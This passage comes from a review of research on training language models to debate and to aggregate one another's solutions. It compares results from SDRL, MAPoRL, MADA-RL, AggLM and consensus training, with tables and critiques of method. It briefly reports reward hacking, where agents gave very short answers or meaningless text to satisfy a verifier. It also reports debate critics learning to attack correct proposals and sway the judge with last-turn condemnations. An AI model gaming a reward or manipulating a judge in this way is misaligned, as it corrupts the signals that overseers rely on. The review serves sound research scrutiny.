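| | SDRL, random pairs | 33.6 | 35.8 | +2.2 |
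| | SDRL, frequency-based pairs | 34.1 | 35.8 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | DAPO | 52.8 | 52.9 | +0.1 |
| | SDRL, random pairs | 53.7 | 55.6 | +1.9 |
| | SDRL, frequency-based pairs | 54.2 | 57.7 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO | 54.2 | 53.6 | −0.6 |
| | SDRL, random pairs | 56.4 | 60.0 | +3.6 |
| | SDRL, frequency-based pairs | 56.7 | 61.6 | +4.9 |

With the largest model and frequency-based pairs, SDRL training raises accuracy after debate by 8.0 points, from 53.6% to 61.6%. Better first answers account for 2.5 of those points, since first-vote accuracy rises from 54.2% to 56.7%. The other 5.5 come from the debate step, which lowers the baseline's score by 0.6 points but raises the SDRL model's by 4.9.

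The debate gain is the more informative measure here because following the majority can't raise it. It is close to zero for the two Qwen3 baselines. Frequency-based pairing also does better than random pairing on both Qwen3 models, as one would expect if the training's benefit comes from disagreement.

These averages weight small test sets heavily. AIME24, with 30 problems, counts as much as MATH500, with 500. If every problem counted equally, the 8-billion-parameter model would improve by about 4 points instead of 8, and about 2.4 of those 4 points would come from the debate step. The gain would be smaller partly because the baseline already scored 85.3% on MATH500 and had less room to improve there.

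Liu and colleagues also tested a sparse debate, in which each agent reads only some of the others. The first vote happens before any agent reads the others, so it should be about the same in the sparse and full debates. For the two smaller models, it differs by 0.3 to 1.9 points, so a difference of roughly a point or two in these averages could be chance. The 5.5-point difference in the debate step is harder to attribute to chance, although 100 of the 600 problems account for three-quarters of the average.

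The advantage holds across group sizes and arrangements. These results for Qwen3-4B-Base with frequency-based pairs show the vote before and after one round of debate. In centralised debate, one agent combines the others' responses.

| Arrangement | DAPO | SDRL |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 49.6 → 50.5 | 49.8 → 54.4 |
| Five agents | 52.8 → 52.9 | 54.2 → 57.7 |
| Seven agents | 51.6 → 52.7 | 51.0 → 57.1 |
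| Five agents, sparse | 50.9 → 53.5 | 53.4 → 58.6 |
| Five agents, centralised | 47.4 → 50.2 | 49.4 → 54.9 |

Three SDRL agents did better after debate than seven baseline agents. The seven-agent scores are probably too low, because the experimenters had to shorten the responses to fit them all into the prompt, which cut some off before the answer. In debates with more rounds, SDRL stayed ahead of the baseline at every round.

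It is less clear that debate is the best way to use the trained model. Debating and voting score about the same when they use a similar number of responses. A three-agent debate takes six responses and reaches 54.4%, while a five-agent vote takes five and reaches 54.2%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the scores are 35.1% and 34.1%. Larger votes do better. In the separate standalone tests, the SDRL version of Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 65.0% with a vote among four answers on MATH500 and 32 answers on the other sets, compared with 61.6% for the five-agent debate. However, the two tests ran on different software, and the vote used up to three times as many responses as the debate, so a vote among ten answers would be a fairer comparison.

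SDRL also helped when the agents came from different models. Three Qwen3 agents and two Qwen2.5 agents, all trained with SDRL on frequency-based pairs, went from 50.4% to 55.4%, while the same mix of baseline agents went from 49.9% to 52.4%. A team of three SDRL and two baseline agents, all Qwen3, went from 54.0% to 56.9%, so SDRL helps even when some of the agents were not trained with it.

Some of the gain in a mixed team may come from weaker members copying stronger ones. The baseline agents gained 2.5 points in a mixed team, while five copies of Qwen3-4B-Base gained almost nothing, which would fit that explanation.

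Liu and colleagues also looked at reasoning tasks outside mathematics but do not claim that the gains carry over to every field. They are especially cautious about open-ended writing, conversations with users and safety-critical work. A program can reward a correct sum by checking it against an answer key, but a similar reward is much harder to define for an essay or a policy question.

### Working alone, and the effect of extra training

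The improvement is smaller and less even in the standalone tests. The next table gives the average accuracy of a single answer and of a vote, again over the four test sets. The SDRL rows are for frequency-based pairs.

| Model | Training | Single answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | DAPO | 30.8 | 36.2 |
| | SDRL | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | DAPO | 51.1 | 56.2 |
| | SDRL | 52.4 | 60.2 |
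| Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO | 52.7 | 58.0 |
| | SDRL | 56.3 | 65.0 |

Random pairing raised the largest model's single-answer score to 54.8% but slightly lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's, to 50.6%, mostly because its AIME25 accuracy fell from 24.9% to 20.4%.

On the two Qwen3 models, accuracy improved about twice as much or more with voting as with a single answer. With Qwen3-8B-Base, voting added 5.3 points to the baseline and 8.7 points to the SDRL model. One possible reason is that the SDRL model's wrong answers vary more, which makes it easier for the right answer to win. In the "Try Again" experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made a model's answers less varied, so this would be a useful side effect. The accuracy figures alone can't confirm this explanation, and Qwen2.5-3B shows no similar increase in the gain from voting.

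Debate training might help a model that works alone because every second-turn response must contain a full solution, which gives the model practice at solving problems. When both solutions in the pair are wrong, only a new solution earns the reward. But SDRL received more updates than the baseline's 3,200 over 200 steps, because it trained on the second-turn responses too. Some of the improvement might come from the extra training, regardless of its content.

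To test this, Liu and colleagues stopped an SDRL run on Qwen3-4B-Base after 125 steps, when it had used fewer training resources than the full baseline. Accuracy after debate was 55.8%, still above the baseline's 52.9%, but the first vote was 51.8% accurate, slightly below the baseline's 52.8%. The better debate performance therefore does not depend on extra computation, though the full SDRL run's better first answers might. A DAPO run with as many updates as the full SDRL run would test that directly.

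In the same run, the model seems to learn the debate step early. Its debate gain was 4.0 points after 125 steps and 3.5 points after 200. Over those 75 steps the first vote rose by 2.4 points, so almost all of the later progress came from better first answers. This fits the observation that most debate prompts stop providing a training signal as the run continues.

### How individual answers changed

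A vote doesn't show what each agent did, so Liu and colleagues also counted how often individual answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right after one round. The next table shows these changes for Qwen3-4B-Base as percentages of all answers. The SDRL results use frequency-based pairs.

| Test set | Right to wrong, DAPO | Right to wrong, SDRL | Wrong to right, DAPO | Wrong to right, SDRL |
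|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| AMC23 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 14.5 |
| AIME24 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| AIME25 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Average | 3.3 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 9.4 |

The average net correction rate rises from 2.0 to 7.2 points. Judging by the standalone scores, about half of the first answers were wrong, so the baseline corrected roughly one wrong answer in nine and the SDRL model roughly one in five.

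After training, harmful changes became rarer on average, while corrections nearly doubled. The exception is AIME25, where both became more common. The average result is the paper's best evidence that training did more than make the agents readier to adopt a peer's answer, since that alone should have made both kinds of change more common.

The evidence that harmful changes fell comes mainly from MATH500, which is large enough to support the claim. Five agents give 2,500 answers there, and the number that went from right to wrong fell from about 188 to about 122. Corrections rose mainly on the small competition sets. In one run on AIME24, they rose from 4.7% to 10.7%, or from 7 to 16 of 150 answers. Since five agents answer each problem, those 16 corrections could come from as few as four problems.

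Comparing the agents' individual accuracy with the accuracy of their vote helps to separate correction from majority-following. The baseline agents improved by 2.0 points individually, but their vote improved by only 0.1 points, which is the pattern majority-following would produce. The SDRL agents improved by 7.2 points individually, and their vote improved by 3.5. Following the majority could still account for up to half of their individual improvement, but it can't explain the improvement in their vote.

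The counts also combine the effects of training on how agents write solutions and on how they judge them. SDRL agents read solutions by other SDRL agents, while baseline agents read solutions by other baseline agents. If training made correct solutions clearer, answers would change for the better even if the agents had become no better at judging what they read. Giving both models the same fixed set of peer solutions would isolate the change in how they respond to what they read.

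Liu and colleagues checked whether the second-turn responses actually contained critique by having a judge score them on four criteria. The average total rose from 3.17 to 3.74.

| Criterion | DAPO | SDRL |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the conflict | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| Correctness of the critique | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Specificity of the critique | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Engagement with the peer | 0.68 | 0.84 |

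All four scores rose even though the evaluation prompt did not ask for a critique, so the habit of critiquing carried over from training. But about two-thirds of the increase comes from specificity and engagement, which the training prompt asks for and which a wrong response can also have. The correctness score rose by only 0.10, and on AIME24 it went from 0.46 to 0.47, although corrections there more than doubled. If better critiques had caused those corrections, one would expect the critiques to have become noticeably more accurate. The agents may instead have solved the problem again and written a critique to fit the new answer.

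The published experiments have no condition in which an agent reconsiders without seeing its peers' responses, so a second attempt might have produced some of the corrections anyway. That possibility is serious because *The Cost of Consensus (2026)* reports that isolated self-correction does better than unguided debate among copies of one model. The experiments also don't test showing agents their peers' answers without the rationales. The results therefore show that the SDRL model makes better use of a second turn in a debate, but not how much of the benefit depends on the peers' reasoning.

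Another limitation is that the two Qwen3 models are base models, which had not been through the instruction tuning and human feedback that Du and colleagues suspected of making agents agreeable. The result therefore doesn't establish whether the same training would make an already agreeable chat model less deferential.

### When a long wrong solution spreads

On MATH500, debate still lowered the vote accuracy of the SDRL version of Qwen3-4B-Base from 87.0% to 85.9%, but the baseline's fell further, from 86.9% to 83.1%. The SDRL agents' individual accuracy, however, rose by 1.2 points.

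A group's vote can become less accurate while its average agent becomes more accurate. Suppose that on two problems, four of five agents are right before debate and all five are right afterwards. On a third problem, the number of right answers falls from three to two. The agents now give one more right answer in total, but the group's vote on the third problem has changed from right to wrong. Corrections don't improve the vote when the majority was already right, and a single harmful change can make a close vote wrong.

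With frequency-based pairs, however, the vote on MATH500 rose after debate, by 0.3 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.2 points for Qwen3-8B-Base.

Liu and colleagues reproduce one of the failures in detail. The problem was to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), and the correct answer is 2k + 2. In one of the first responses, an agent did the algebra but then answered a different question, what the coefficient of k is, and gave 2 as its final answer. After debate, more agents switched to the wrong answer. By the second round, at least two responses opened with the question about the coefficient.

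The mistake was easy to catch because the agents could see the original problem and the algebra was simple. This looks much more like adopting a peer's framing than being misled by a plausible argument. This is a single example that the paper includes to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

The wrong responses were also much longer. Before debate, right responses averaged 2,227 tokens and wrong ones 7,121. After four rounds, the averages were 3,412 and 5,826. Liu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-4B has memorised the answers to many easy problems and gives them with little reasoning. A long wrong solution then takes up most of what the agents read and makes later responses more likely to repeat its error.

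This could be true, but the lengths have another possible explanation. Models tend to write more and make more mistakes on problems that are hard for them, so long wrong solutions would be common whether or not length makes them persuasive. The case does count against one shortcut described earlier, a firm preference for shorter solutions. If SDRL had taught the agents that preference, they should have kept 2k + 2. An experimenter could test the effect of length by padding or trimming the same solutions without changing their answers, then counting how many agents switch.

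## Training several models or separate roles together

SDRL trains one model, which reads only its own solutions during training. Other groups train several models in a debate, or train some models to propose answers and others to revise them. These designs take more compute, so it matters whether models learn anything from them that they would not learn from single-model training.

### Joint training in MAPoRL

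In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained language models together in the cooperative debate that Du and colleagues introduced. All the agents share one frozen base model, and each has its own adapter for each turn. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, here less than 0.2% of the model.

The reward comes from a verifier, another language model that estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is right. Park and colleagues trained it on right and wrong solutions from the base model. It classified 91% of solutions correctly on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and 92% on ANLI, a test of whether a passage supports a statement. The agents soon learned to score well without reasoning better. Some gave very short answers, and on ANLI some wrote meaningless text to reach the minimum length. Park and colleagues added penalties and an extra check to discourage this.

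An answer's reward can also depend on later turns in the debate. In the paper's main formula, the reward averages the verifier's score for the answer with the group's average score in each later turn. If an agent scores 0.2 in the first turn and the group then averages 0.7 and 0.9, the first answer earns (0.2 + 0.7 + 0.9) ÷ 3 = 0.6, so a wrong answer can still earn a reward if it helps the others. However, the listed experiment settings specify a simpler reward that averages only the agent's own scores.

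Park and colleagues also tested four optional bonuses for correcting oneself and for influencing others:

| Event | Bonus |
|---|---|
| An agent corrects its answer when the majority is right | α₁ |
| An agent corrects its answer when the majority is wrong | α₀ |
| The majority becomes right after the agent gave a right answer | β₁ |
| The majority becomes right after the agent gave a wrong answer | β₀ |

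A change from right to wrong is penalised by the same amount. The α₁ bonus rewards an agent for joining a correct majority and penalises it for leaving one. With α₁ set to 2, agents left a correct majority in 2.7% of cases, down from 5.3%. Corrections when the majority was correct also fell, from 22.9% to 21.9%, so the net gain was 1.7 points.

The α₀ bonus is more relevant to deference, because it rewards agents for being right when the majority is wrong. It had no visible effect on corrections minus harmful changes, which stayed at 6.8 points, although Park and colleagues report a relative improvement of 2.6%. Apart from one entry that looks like a misprint, the persuasion bonuses changed the corresponding net figures by less than 0.3 points.

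### The argument for training together

Park and colleagues use a simple game to argue that training one agent alone is not enough. The game has two players and two turns. In each turn, each player either acts independently or collaborates by contributing an exploratory idea. Collaborating is less likely to succeed immediately, but if both players do it in the first turn, they solve the problem in the second.

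Suppose acting independently is worth 0.5 per turn, exploring is worth 0.3, and a joint solution is worth 1. A player who always acts independently collects 1.0. A player who explores first collects 1.3 if the partner does too, and 0.8 otherwise. Exploring therefore pays only if the partner explores at least 40% of the time, and a model trained beside a less cooperative partner would learn not to bother. Park and colleagues show that two players who learn together will settle on exploring if

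value of a joint solution > 3 × value of acting independently − 2 × value of exploring

Here the right-hand side is 0.9, so they collaborate. But this condition holds exactly when exploring is the better choice against a partner that explores half the time. In the two-turn game, training with a fixed partner that explores at random half the time would therefore produce the same behavior as joint training.

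In simulations with 10 and 20 turns, learners trained together collaborated far more than a single learner trained with a fixed partner that collaborated 50% to 70% of the time. Some of these games were very hard to win with a fixed partner. The hardest ten-turn version required nine joint contributions, and a partner that collaborates 70% of the time makes nine in a row only 4% of the time.

It is also unclear whether debate resembles this game. An agent can read and check a peer's solution without having to accept a worse answer now for a better one later. SDRL improved debate by training one model on its own solutions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that joint training is necessary. Park and colleagues' language-model experiments don't test that claim directly, because none of them trains a single agent by reinforcement learning.

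### What joint training changed

In the main experiments, Park and colleagues trained two copies of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on three-turn debates and tested the result with three agents. They trained only the second and third turns, so training did not change the first vote. The clearest figures come from a transfer test, in which agents trained on one task debated another. The table gives the accuracy of the vote after each turn.

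| Training task → test task | Agents | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI → word problems | Untrained | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
| | Trained | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| Word problems → ANLI | Untrained | 48.2% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| | Trained | 48.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

The trained agents gained 4.3 and 2.5 points from debate on the two test sets, while the untrained agents lost accuracy. Each test set has more than a thousand questions, so chance affects these figures less than it affects results on thirty competition problems. Almost half of the 8-point difference between the groups on word problems comes from the untrained agents getting worse.

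Following the majority can't explain a gain in the vote's accuracy, but the verifier's scores might. After the first turn, the prompt shows each agent the verifier's score for every answer and describes the scores as "generally quite reliable". An agent could learn to adopt the highest-scoring answer, or to try again when all the scores are low, without judging any reasoning itself. Either strategy would also help it leave a wrong majority. Hiding the scores in a test would show how well the agents do without them.

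Agents clearly made some corrections without copying. In one published example, a serum makes a person grow an arm every three days and a leg every five, and the task is to find how many limbs grow in fifteen days. The agents first answered 2, 12 and 4, and the verifier scored all three answers below 0.17. In the next turn, all three trained agents gave the correct answer, 8. They had no right answer to copy, though two of the first solutions already contained the five arms and three legs. The low scores indicated that something was wrong, and the prompt included an instruction to avoid repeating earlier answers.

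The verifier can also mislead agents. In another example, Phi-3 corrected its answer to a problem about the stars on a flag, but the verifier gave the correct answer a score of only 0.224. Without training, the agents spread a mistake instead. Qwen2.5's first response included made-up rows of seven stars, and Phi-3 included one of those rows in its next response.

Park and colleagues also tried training by imitation. They generated 12,800 debates with untrained agents, kept the best 1,280 and trained a model to reproduce them. Accuracy on word problems fell to 57.8% in the second turn and 52.5% in the third, both about 11 points below the untrained agents. This is weak evidence against imitation in general, because there were few examples and the selection required a correct final vote but did not require any agent to have corrected a mistake. Many of the selected debates may have shown agents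 repeating an answer that was right from the start.

### A comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning

In *MARTI*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make a comparison that is missing from the MAPoRL experiments. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct either alone or in a debate between two agents, and compared methods that use four responses per question. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematical test sets.

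| Method | Untrained | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 16.0% | 28.7% |
| Vote among four answers | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Debate between two agents | 19.5% | 32.1% |

Untrained debate does slightly worse than voting, while trained debate does 2.1 points better. But Zhang and colleagues do not report what happens when the model trained alone takes part in a debate, so ordinary training might account for some or all of the gain by making the solutions easier to use.

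The paper's highest scores, on the AIME competition, come from a different experiment in which the models trained on the benchmark's own questions, so they are not evidence of how well the agents would debate new questions.

### Separate generators and critics

MAPoRL gives every agent the same job, whereas *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam et al., 2025) divides the work between generators, which answer first, and critics, which read the answers and revise them. It uses debates to produce examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce chosen responses. Each agent trains on different data so that they specialise. Imitation can therefore be part of a successful method, despite the failed run in MAPoRL.

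Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, kept the two roles but trained them with reinforcement learning. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and trained three generators and three critics as adapters on separate sets of 7,500 maths problems. Training has two stages:

1. Each generator learns alone through GRPO. A right answer earns 2 points, and a length term adds up to 0.5 for a short response or subtracts up to 0.5 for a long one. Wrong answers never earn a bonus for being short.
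2. The generators answer the training problems. Each critic reads a problem with all three answers, writes its own solution and receives the same kind of reward.

The generators never learn from what the critics do, so this is specialised training, not joint training in MAPoRL's sense. What is new is the formula for the critic's advantage:

critic's advantage = 2 × (correct − generators' mean accuracy) + length term

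Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one of the three generators is right, their mean accuracy is 1/3. A right critic then gets 2 × (1 − 1/3) = +1.33 and a wrong one gets −0.67, before the length term. If all three generators are right, a right critic gets 0 and a wrong one gets −2.

Pulici and colleagues argue that this teaches critics to improve on the generators instead of simply producing correct answers. The trained critics averaged 41.9% on five mathematical benchmarks, compared with 39.9% for six copies of the base model in the same roles. The difference is statistically clear across ten repeated tests of the trained models, but those repeats do not measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

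### What the critic's advantage can teach

The size of the advantage depends on the generators, but the difference between a right and a wrong response does not:

| Generators right | Right critic | Wrong critic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.00 | 0 | 2 |
| One | +1.33 | −0.67 | 2 |
| Two | +0.67 | −1.33 | 2 |
| All three | 0 | −2.00 | 2 |

Policy-gradient training moves a model's weights in the direction that makes each response more likely, multiplied by that response's advantage. The generators' accuracy enters as a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward. It is fixed before the critic writes anything. If b is the baseline and π(y) is the probability of response y, the baseline's contribution to the average update is

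−b × Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = −b × ∇Σ π(y) = −b × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1, so their sum can't change. On average, therefore, the critic learns exactly what it would learn from 2 points for a right answer plus the length term. The formula doesn't give extra weight to questions that the generators got wrong. (The cap on updates complicates this slightly, because it treats positive and negative advantages differently.)

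The baseline could still help by making individual updates less noisy. In standard GRPO, the baseline is the average reward of the critic's own group, which here has only four responses. If all four are right, their correctness provides no training signal, whereas the new formula makes all four more likely unless every generator was right too. This difference might speed up learning or add noise. Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse the effect on variance.

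Another possible cause is a change in normalisation, which could make critics more accurate simply by reducing the pressure to be brief. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, but the critic's formula does not. Suppose all four responses are right and their lengths are evenly spaced, with length terms of +0.5, +0.17, −0.17 and −0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Standard GRPO would then push the critic towards short answers about as strongly as it normally pushes it towards right ones. Under the new formula, the length term never exceeds 0.5 in either direction.

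The training data also matters. Pulici and colleagues trained a second set of critics with standard GRPO. These critics also practised revising other agents' answers, and they reached 41.1%, so 1.2 points of the 2.0-point gain do not require the new advantage. The remaining 0.8 points could be due to chance (p = 0.095).

A similar calculation applies to MARTI, which adjusts each reward by comparing it with the agent's record in earlier turns. One version adds a multiple of the current reward minus the past average. The other adds a multiple of

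past average × reward − (1 − past average) × (1 − reward)

which simplifies to reward + past average − 1. In both versions, the past average is fixed before the current response, so it acts as a baseline and the rest only makes the reward larger. If each turn trains on its own reward, neither version gives the agent an additional reason to correct a mistake. Yet when Zhang and colleagues removed the adjustment, debate accuracy with Qwen2.5-3B fell from 45.6% to 36.6%. The adjustment may have stabilised training, but the drop is not evidence that agents learned to value improvement over correctness.

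### Did the critics become better at correcting errors?

Pulici and colleagues base their explanation mainly on the critic improvement rate, the percentage of questions on which the critics' final answer corrects the generators' consensus. The rate was 19.6% for MADA-RL, 18.5% for the base model, and 19.3% for Open-RS2, another version of the base model with no debate training. They do not give a rate for critics trained with standard GRPO, so MADA-RL's increase over the base model can't be attributed to the new advantage.

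The rate also leaves out right answers that the critics replaced with wrong ones. The critics probably did this often, because they were only 5.2 points more accurate than the average generator. And a model whose generators make fewer mistakes has less to correct. DeepScaleR, which other researchers trained from the same base model with ordinary reinforcement learning, had a rate of only 16.9% but the highest accuracy after debate.

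The next table compares accuracy with and without debate. For MADA-RL, the single answer comes from a generator. STILL-3 is another model trained to solve problems alone, and in the version shown in the table, only its adapter was trained.

| Model | Single answer | After debate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.1% | 39.9% | 3.8 |
| STILL-3, adapter only | 36.3% | 41.3% | 5.0 |
| MADA-RL | 36.7% | 41.9% | 5.2 |
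| DeepScaleR | 39.3% | 44.3% | 5.0 |

MADA-RL gains the most from debate, but two models that were not trained for debate gain nearly as much. Fully trained STILL-3 also scores higher than MADA-RL after debate, at 43.1%. Pulici and colleagues point out that DeepScaleR and STILL-3 were trained on much more data, with all of their roughly 1.8 billion parameters updated, while MADA-RL had 110 million trained parameters. With a comparable number of trained parameters, MADA-RL beats the adapter version of DeepScaleR, which scores 40.5%, but is not clearly better than the adapter version of STILL-3.

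The "after debate" figures are the average accuracy of individual critics, not of a vote. A vote among the three generators might produce much of the same increase, and Pulici and colleagues did not compare debate with voting using equal amounts of computation. Their results also don't show that the agents in each role need to differ. When all three generators shared one adapter and all three critics shared another, accuracy was 41.3%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

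### Training one model to combine solutions

An aggregator reads several solutions and writes one final answer instead of taking a vote. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained an aggregator called AggLM from Qwen3-1.7B. It reads eight independent solutions to a maths problem and is told in the prompt that any, all or none of them may be right. AggLM receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

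This table averages their results over four competition test sets of 30 problems each. The same AggLM receives solutions from the small model that produced its training data and from a larger one.

| Method | Solutions from Qwen3-1.7B | Solutions from Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 33.0% | 57.8% |
| Vote among eight | 42.4% | 65.3% |
| Untrained aggregator | 41.5% | 65.7% |
| AggLM | 46.5% | 68.9% |
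| At least one of eight is right | 54.7% | 74.1% |

With the small model's solutions, AggLM beats the vote by 4.1 points. A perfect selector would beat the vote by 12.3 points, so AggLM achieves about a third of that gain, though some of its improvement comes from answers that none of the eight solutions gave.

The results with the larger model are especially useful for showing whether AggLM uses the solutions it reads or solves the problems itself. Qwen3-1.7B, the model AggLM is built on, solves about a third of these problems alone. AggLM gets 68.9% right when it reads the 8-billion-parameter model's solutions, so it can't be ignoring them and starting again. It also does better than the vote, so it is using more than the number of solutions that agree, perhaps the quality of their reasoning or some feature of the text that correlates with being right.

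Zhao and colleagues don't count how often AggLM recovers correct minority answers, so it is harder to tell how well it does this. Its advantage over voting is largest when the most common answer appears in only a few of the eight solutions. When most solutions agree, it does about as well as voting. This pattern is consistent with AggLM choosing well among scattered answers, but it isn't evidence that AggLM can often reject an answer that six or seven solutions share.

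In one published example, AggLM is given eight solutions, only one of which is right. The problem asks how many amounts from 1 to 1,000 cents a simple rule for choosing coins can make with the fewest possible coins. AggLM finds the right answer, 610, but its explanation is inconsistent. Its formula produces 40 failing amounts for each of ten remainders, but it then uses 39 for each, the figure in the correct solution. AggLM's thinking includes a valid reason to use 39, but its final explanation gives a different one. AggLM therefore picked the right solution without showing that it could reproduce the argument.

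In another example, all eight solutions are wrong. AggLM calculates 510, then considers changing its answer only because one solution gives 508. It keeps 510, which is correct.

The mix of training examples mattered a great deal. Zhao and colleagues call a set of solutions hard if its most common answer is wrong and easy if that answer is right. They kept every hard set and varied the number of easy ones.

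| Easy sets per 100 hard sets | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 50 | 46.5% |
| 270 (all of them) | 43.0% |

With all the data, the most common answer is right in 73% of sets, so an aggregator can earn the reward 73% of the time by always following the majority. Training on this mix produces a model barely better than a vote. With 50 easy sets, where the majority is right, for every 100 hard ones, where it is wrong, following the majority succeeds only a third of the time, and the aggregator needs a better strategy. A correctness reward therefore gives a model much more incentive to judge its peers' answers when those peers are often wrong together. With no easy sets, however, a model could learn to distrust the majority even when it is right.

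### When a judge decides the reward

In adversarial debate, the reward depends on convincing a judge. Researchers tested this kind of training with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, on difficult competition maths problems. One copy, the proposer, wrote a solution, and another, the critic, attacked it. A third model, which did not see the answer key, judged whether the solution was valid. The proposer won if the judge accepted the solution, and the critic won if the judge rejected it, even if the solution was correct.

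The researchers also trained the proposer without a critic, once with the judge's verdict alone as its reward and once with a reward for correct answers. Proposals became more accurate in every run. When the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, both versions of debate did better than training on the judge's verdict alone but worse than training on correctness. When the judge was another copy of Qwen, the results were too close to rank the methods clearly. The ranking is only suggestive, because the researchers ran each method once and put more effort into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the judge alone.

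The critics learned to attack nearly every proposal, including correct ones, in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version of the debate, some first agreed that the proposal was correct and then condemned it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more correct proposals.

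The proposer could keep improving because training depends on differences between rewards. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge accepts 20% of correct proposals and 5% of wrong ones. Most proposals lose, but correct ones still get a higher reward on average, so training makes them more likely. Training doesn't favor accuracy in the critic this way, because a false objection that succeeds gets the same reward as a true one.

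MAPoRL guards against this by giving an agent persuasion bonuses only when the majority becomes right. MADA-RL uses the word "critic" differently, for an agent that writes its own solution and is rewarded for being right. Such a critic gains nothing by persuading anyone that a correct answer is wrong. Both safeguards require an answer key or a reliable verifier during training. A judge can score arguments on questions that have neither, but critics can then learn to exploit whatever persuades the judge.

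### Effects on working alone

Park and colleagues also tested their trained agents without showing them peers' answers. On word problems, the original model got 60.9% right, and the agents trained for the second and third turns got 60.4% and 61.1%. On ANLI, the figures were 45.1%, 45.8% and 45.3%. The training therefore improved how the agents used the debate, but not their knowledge of the subject or their ability to solve problems alone. However, the agents never practised answering alone, because their training began with the second turn.

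MADA-RL's generators practised alone, and improved only from 36.1% to 36.7%. Pulici and colleagues didn't test the critics without the generators' answers, so their results don't show whether learning to revise made a model better at solving problems. In the judged debates, the proposer writes its proposals before reading any criticism, so they are standalone answers. The proposals became more accurate, but they also did so without a critic, and with the weak judge their accuracy improved most when the reward was for correctness.

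Zhao and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether learning to solve problems and learning to aggregate solutions help each other. They trained one model on both tasks and compared it with models trained on only one. As an aggregator, it scored 45.7%, close to the 46.5% scored by AggLM, which was trained only to aggregate. When solving problems on its own, it scored 34.3%, compared with 34.5% for a model trained only to solve the same problems. Both did slightly better than the original model, which scored 33.0%.

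Zhao and colleagues compared models trained on the same problems and found no standalone benefit from learning to aggregate, which makes the standalone gains from SDRL harder to interpret. SDRL also trains one model on both tasks, but with more updates than its baseline. The two experiments also started from different kinds of model. SDRL's largest was a base model, while AggLM's could already reason at length and may have had less to gain from writing more full solutions.

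## Training on agreement instead of verified answers

Self-debate training and AggLM both need questions with verified answers. Without an answer key, training can instead use a consensus reward, which treats the most common answer in a group of models as correct. A model gets the reward for matching that answer, even if it is wrong.

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces multi-agent consensus alignment (MACA), a method that trains models on agreement instead of verified answers. It reports large gains both in debate and when a model works alone. However, a model trained to agree may also agree with wrong answers.

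### From a debate to a training signal

1. Three copies of one model debate a question for two rounds. Samanta and colleagues count the independent answers as the first round, so there is only one exchange.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label. Final responses that give it are preferred, and the rest are rejected. If all three answers differ, a random tie-break decides.
3. The model trains on this split. The training prompts include the peers' solutions, so the model practises second-turn responses.

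The consensus reward for a response y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = 1 if A(y) = â(x), and 0 otherwise

where A(y) is the final answer in the response and â(x) is the majority's answer.

Samanta and colleagues tried four ways of learning from the split between preferred and rejected responses. Imitation (supervised fine-tuning) uses only the preferred responses. With GRPO, the model writes new responses to the same prompts and earns the consensus reward for each one that matches the stored majority answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares a preferred response with a rejected one from the same debate, so it cannot learn from unanimous debates. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) treats each response separately as good or bad, so it can also use unanimous debates.

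For one pair of responses, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺|x) ÷ π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) ÷ π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole response, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. β, usually 0.1 here, sets how strongly a change in probability affects the loss.

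At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻, the bracket rises to 1.386 and the loss falls to 0.626. The loss also falls if the probability of y⁺ stays the same and only that of y⁻ decreases. This is roughly what happened in training, and Samanta and colleagues conclude that their method works mainly by discouraging minority answers.

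They also seem to overstate the difference between DPO and GRPO when they argue that DPO learns from whole chains of reasoning and GRPO from a single number. Both methods adjust the probability of every word in a response, and in both, the final answer alone determines the direction of the adjustment.

### Gains in debate and alone

The experiments used four small instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each trained on 1,500 questions from a mathematics dataset and answered 500 others from the same dataset. Llama-8B improved the most on MATH, a set of competition problems.

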